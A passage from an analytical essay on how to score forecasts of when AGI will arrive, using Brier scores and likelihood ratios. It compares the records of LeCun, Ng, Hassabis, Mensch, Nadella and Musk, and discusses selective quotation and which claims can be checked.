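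Brier had a way to separate skill from this sort of luck. In his example it rained on three of ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 on his scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, which showed that the forecaster could distinguish wet days from dry ones. The equivalent baseline for AGI is a forecast of zero every year, because AGI has never arrived. No skeptic can beat that baseline until AGI arrives, and then only by having given it some chance beforehand.

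The long forecasts also remain untested. The claims whose deadlines have passed covered one or two years each, while LeCun's five-year claim has two years left, Robin Li's runs to 2034, and Ng's "decades" runs to at least the 2040s. The 7-year forecaster gave the skeptics roughly a three-in-four chance of being right about 2024 to 2026, so they barely disagreed about that period.

Three years without AGI favor the skeptics by 2.6 to 1 over anyone who shared Musk's dates, but only slightly over someone who expected AGI in about 2031. Musk was the only leader among the main short-timeline forecasters whose date for AGI passed, so the skeptics clearly beat only him and a few less famous people. Their courage in speaking up deserves respect, but it doesn't change either ratio, because the ratios depend on how probable each view made the outcome.

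Executives who expected AGI later stood to lose more if it arrived than they gained when it didn't. If AGI had arrived by the end of 2026, the evidence would have favored the 7-year view over the 30-year view by 3.8 to 1. Anyone who backs the more likely outcome usually gains a little and occasionally loses a lot, so both good and bad skeptics would be expected to have a short run of wins.

### What the progress is worth

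AI also improved a great deal in those three years, and a fair comparison has to include that. Suppose the 30-year view made the progress seen by 2026 half as likely as the 7-year view did. The combined ratio is then

1.26 × 0.5 = 0.63,

and the order reverses, with the 7-year view ahead by about 1.6 to 1. The "half" has to compare the two views only across futures in which AGI hasn't arrived, since the 1.26 already accounts for its absence.

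Even if the 2-year view predicted the progress as well as the 7-year view did, it would still trail the 7-year view by 2.1 to 1. It would also trail the 30-year view by 1.3 to 1, even after the halving.

Nobody measured the "half," but any factor below about 0.8 reverses the order and puts the 7-year view ahead. The dispute is therefore over whether the models of 2026 should have seemed at least a fifth less likely to someone who expected a 30-year wait than to someone who expected a 7-year wait.

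In 2024, people who expected a long wait for AGI commonly argued that language models couldn't really reason, made too many errors for long tasks or were running out of text. Each of those reasons also made near-perfect scores on FrontierMath's hardest problems, or software agents that finish half of their 12-hour tasks, seem unlikely within three years. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses similar reasoning. It treats 2025's progress on software tasks, which was on or somewhat above the earlier trend, as evidence that fairly fast progress will last longer. It expected the length of task that models can do to double about every 170 days, but later measurements put the doubling time nearer four months.

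FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares researchers who had published at least two precise forecasts with similar definitions of AGI. Of these, everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved AGI earlier. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) gives Karpathy as an example of the change in mood. Two months after forecasting that AGI was about a decade away, Karpathy tried new coding agents and said he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer."

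The opposing argument is that a long forecast needn't predict slow progress. Ng expected agents to improve and models to do better once they could work through a problem in steps, yet he still put AGI decades away. In his view, getting AI to learn unfamiliar work the way a person does will take that long. On that view, high scores in mathematics are unsurprising. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and people who concluded that human-level AI was close were wrong. Companies also train their models to do well on what the best-known tests measure, so high scores are likely whichever view is right.

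*The tables have turned on AI sceptics* quotes Witkin, a critic of METR's graph of task lengths, as saying that "the proper update is zero." He was talking about that one graph, and a reader who distrusts it can reasonably give it no weight. But an update of zero would be too small for AI progress as a whole, because the rise in mathematics scores doesn't depend on METR's choice of tasks.

The revisions of early 2026 support the "half" less than they seem to. Most of the changes that FutureSearch records for 2025 moved AGI later, and only one person, Benjamin Todd, moved it closer. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin describes how the first reasoning models excited many people, including him, before they changed their minds again. These forecasters also read each other and watch the same releases, so a dozen of them moving together is closer to one independent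 opinion than to twelve.

A factor of one half is fair to someone whose long timeline rested on limits that language models have since passed. It is too harsh on Ng, because most of the abilities he considers missing are still missing, and a factor between 0.8 and 1 seems more reasonable for his view. Nobody recorded in 2024 how much progress each view predicted, so anyone who chooses a factor now already knows what result it will produce. The choice determines which view comes out ahead, but the lead is small. Even a factor of one quarter would put the 7-year view ahead by only about 3.2 to 1.

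### One outcome and many quotations

Press accounts add a further problem, because reporters tend to look up old forecasts only after they know what happened. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) show in *Forecaster's Dilemma* how badly this can mislead. They simulated three ways of forecasting a quantity over 10,000 cases. The first used all the available information, the second always gave the long-run average, and the third, the "extremist," added a large fixed amount to the best forecast.

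| Forecaster | Average squared error, all cases | Average squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all information | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always gives the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all cases but the best when only the highest outcomes are counted, although he knows nothing that the first forecaster doesn't. Lerch and colleagues point out that after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, the public assumed that the economists who had predicted it were more skilled than others, without asking what else they had predicted.

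Reporters will quote Musk if AGI arrives in 2028, with some omitting that he predicted 2025, and Ng if it hasn't arrived by 2040. This bias toward forecasters who look right already favors the skeptics, because when AGI hasn't arrived, people look for those who said it wouldn't.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) recommends grouping forecasts by what they predicted and averaging the outcomes in each group. For weather, that means checking whether it rained on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. This method doesn't work for forecasts of AGI's date, because all the forecasts for any given year share one outcome, so the average in each group is either zero or one.

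Smaller predictions about what AI will be able to do are more useful for judging skeptics, because there are many of them and some can be right while others are wrong. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks on his and Brundage's list by the end of 2025, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks him correct. Its author, Jessica Taylor, predicted in 2023 that AI in 2025 would still fail at some puzzle that was easy for people and similar to a particular word-sequence problem. She marks herself wrong and says she underestimated the models. Two results are weak evidence, but a hundred like them would be a much better measure of a skeptic's judgment than three years without AGI.

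Repetition can also make a record look longer than it is. Suppose the 30-year forecaster said "not this year" at the start of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Each year without AGI favors that view over the 7-year view by about 1.08 to 1, and

1.08³ ≈ 1.26,

which is exactly what the single three-year forecast earned. Repeating it in ten interviews a year would add nothing. LeCun's two correct claims overlap in the same way, because the two years to November 2026 include all of 2025. He should get credit for two years without human-level AI, not for three.

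Lists of predictions can hide this. The AI Prophecy Index (2025), an online ledger with AI-assisted grading, tracks 56 predictions from only three people. Its grading can be generous. It confirmed a forecast of $100 billion a year in AI revenue partly by counting all the cloud revenue of Microsoft, Google and Amazon, including sales of ordinary storage and computing.

The ledger's hit rate counts only predictions that have resolved, which would distort a record on AGI. A prediction about whether AGI will arrive by 2034 can resolve early only if AGI arrives, so until the deadline, optimists can be scored only as right and doubters only as wrong.

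### The missing probabilities

Most statements in this debate can't receive a Brier score because they contain no probability. FutureSearch complains that famous people in AI mostly don't make specific predictions and rarely update the ones they make. Among the five skeptics, only Hassabis has accepted a probability for AGI by a date, which was 50% by the end of the decade. That is an honest expression of uncertainty, but it scores 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by then.

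Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, gave a more informative forecast in 2025. He put the chance of AGI by the end of 2028 at 75%, defining AGI as AI that can replace people at lower cost in most jobs, weighted by each job's power. His Brier score will be 0.06 if AGI arrives by then and 0.56 if it doesn't.

A reader can sometimes convert a verbal forecast into a probability without the exact number mattering much. LeCun's "certainly not next year" gets a Brier score of 0.0001 if it meant a 1% chance of AGI in 2025, and 0.01 if it meant 10%. Both scores are excellent, but most people would also have got this question right.

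Ng's forecast that AGI is "decades away" can't be converted into a single probability, because the phrase fits very different ones. A forecaster who assumes AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does, with a median wait of 30 years, gives it a 37% chance of arriving within 20 years. The phrase could also be used by someone who puts that chance at 1%.

A bet can indicate how likely someone thinks an outcome is, even if they won't state a probability. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI forecaster, bet a mathematician that by about 2030 AI could write number-theory papers good enough for a leading journal, at no more than $100,000 each. He got odds of 3 to 1 in his favor, so the bet made sense for him if he thought the chance was above 25%. Bets can also indicate what doubters believe. In the comments on *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, one reader offers to bet up to $10,000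 against short timelines or the effects they imply.

The date in that title makes the claim easy to check, but even if the claim proved correct, it would be weak evidence about the longer timelines. Six years without AGI would favor the 30-year view over the 7-year view by 1.6 to 1.

### What each of the five can answer for

The table sorts the five executives' main statements by whether their wording allows them to be judged right or wrong. Each date is the earliest at which a claim that AGI is far off could prove right, or the latest at which a forecast of AGI's arrival could come true. Many of the statements would be settled sooner if AGI arrived early.

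| Executive | Scorable now | Scorable later | Not scorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | No AGI in 2025; no human-level AI within two years of November 2024 (both right by his standard) | No "country of geniuses" in 2027 (end of 2027); no AGI within five years (December 2028); LLMs no longer central (May 2028 to January 2030) | "Years to decades"; "quite possible" within a decade; "no such thing as AGI" |
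| Hassabis | Nothing on AGI's date | AGI in two to three years (October 2029); even odds (end of 2030); five to ten years (January 2036) | "Pretty much on track" |
| Ng | Nothing on AGI's date | "At least decades away" (2044); 30 to 50 years (2053 to 2073) | Unsure whether AGI will come in our lifetime |
| Mensch | Nothing | Nothing | "I don't believe in AGI"; AGI as a "north star" |
| Nadella | Nothing on AGI | Too many data centres and falling prices (end of 2028), which bears on AGI only indirectly | World growth of 10% as a benchmark; "AGI-pilled" |

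LeCun is the only one of the five with forecasts of AGI dates that can already be scored. He has also made the most claims with deadlines by 2030, including one about 2027 that directly contradicts Amodei. His statement that human-level AI is "quite possible" within a decade belongs in the last column because it could be true even if human-level AI doesn't arrive by then.

Hassabis can't claim credit for predicting the past three years without AGI, although in 2025 he was among those with later forecasts. He had said AGI would probably arrive some years after 2027, but he hadn't ruled out its arriving before then.

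Ng's forecast that AGI is decades away can't be confirmed before 2044, although the arrival of AGI could disprove it at any time. His Turing-AGI Test and his doubts about office work could give an earlier result.

Mensch and Nadella would need only a more precise question to give a forecast. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's demanding definition of AGI, a system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor, and outperform top professionals on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The institute's panel of experts decides by majority whether a system qualifies. Someone who dislikes the term AGI could still give a probability for such a system by the end of 2030, since the definition covers only what it can do and what it costs.
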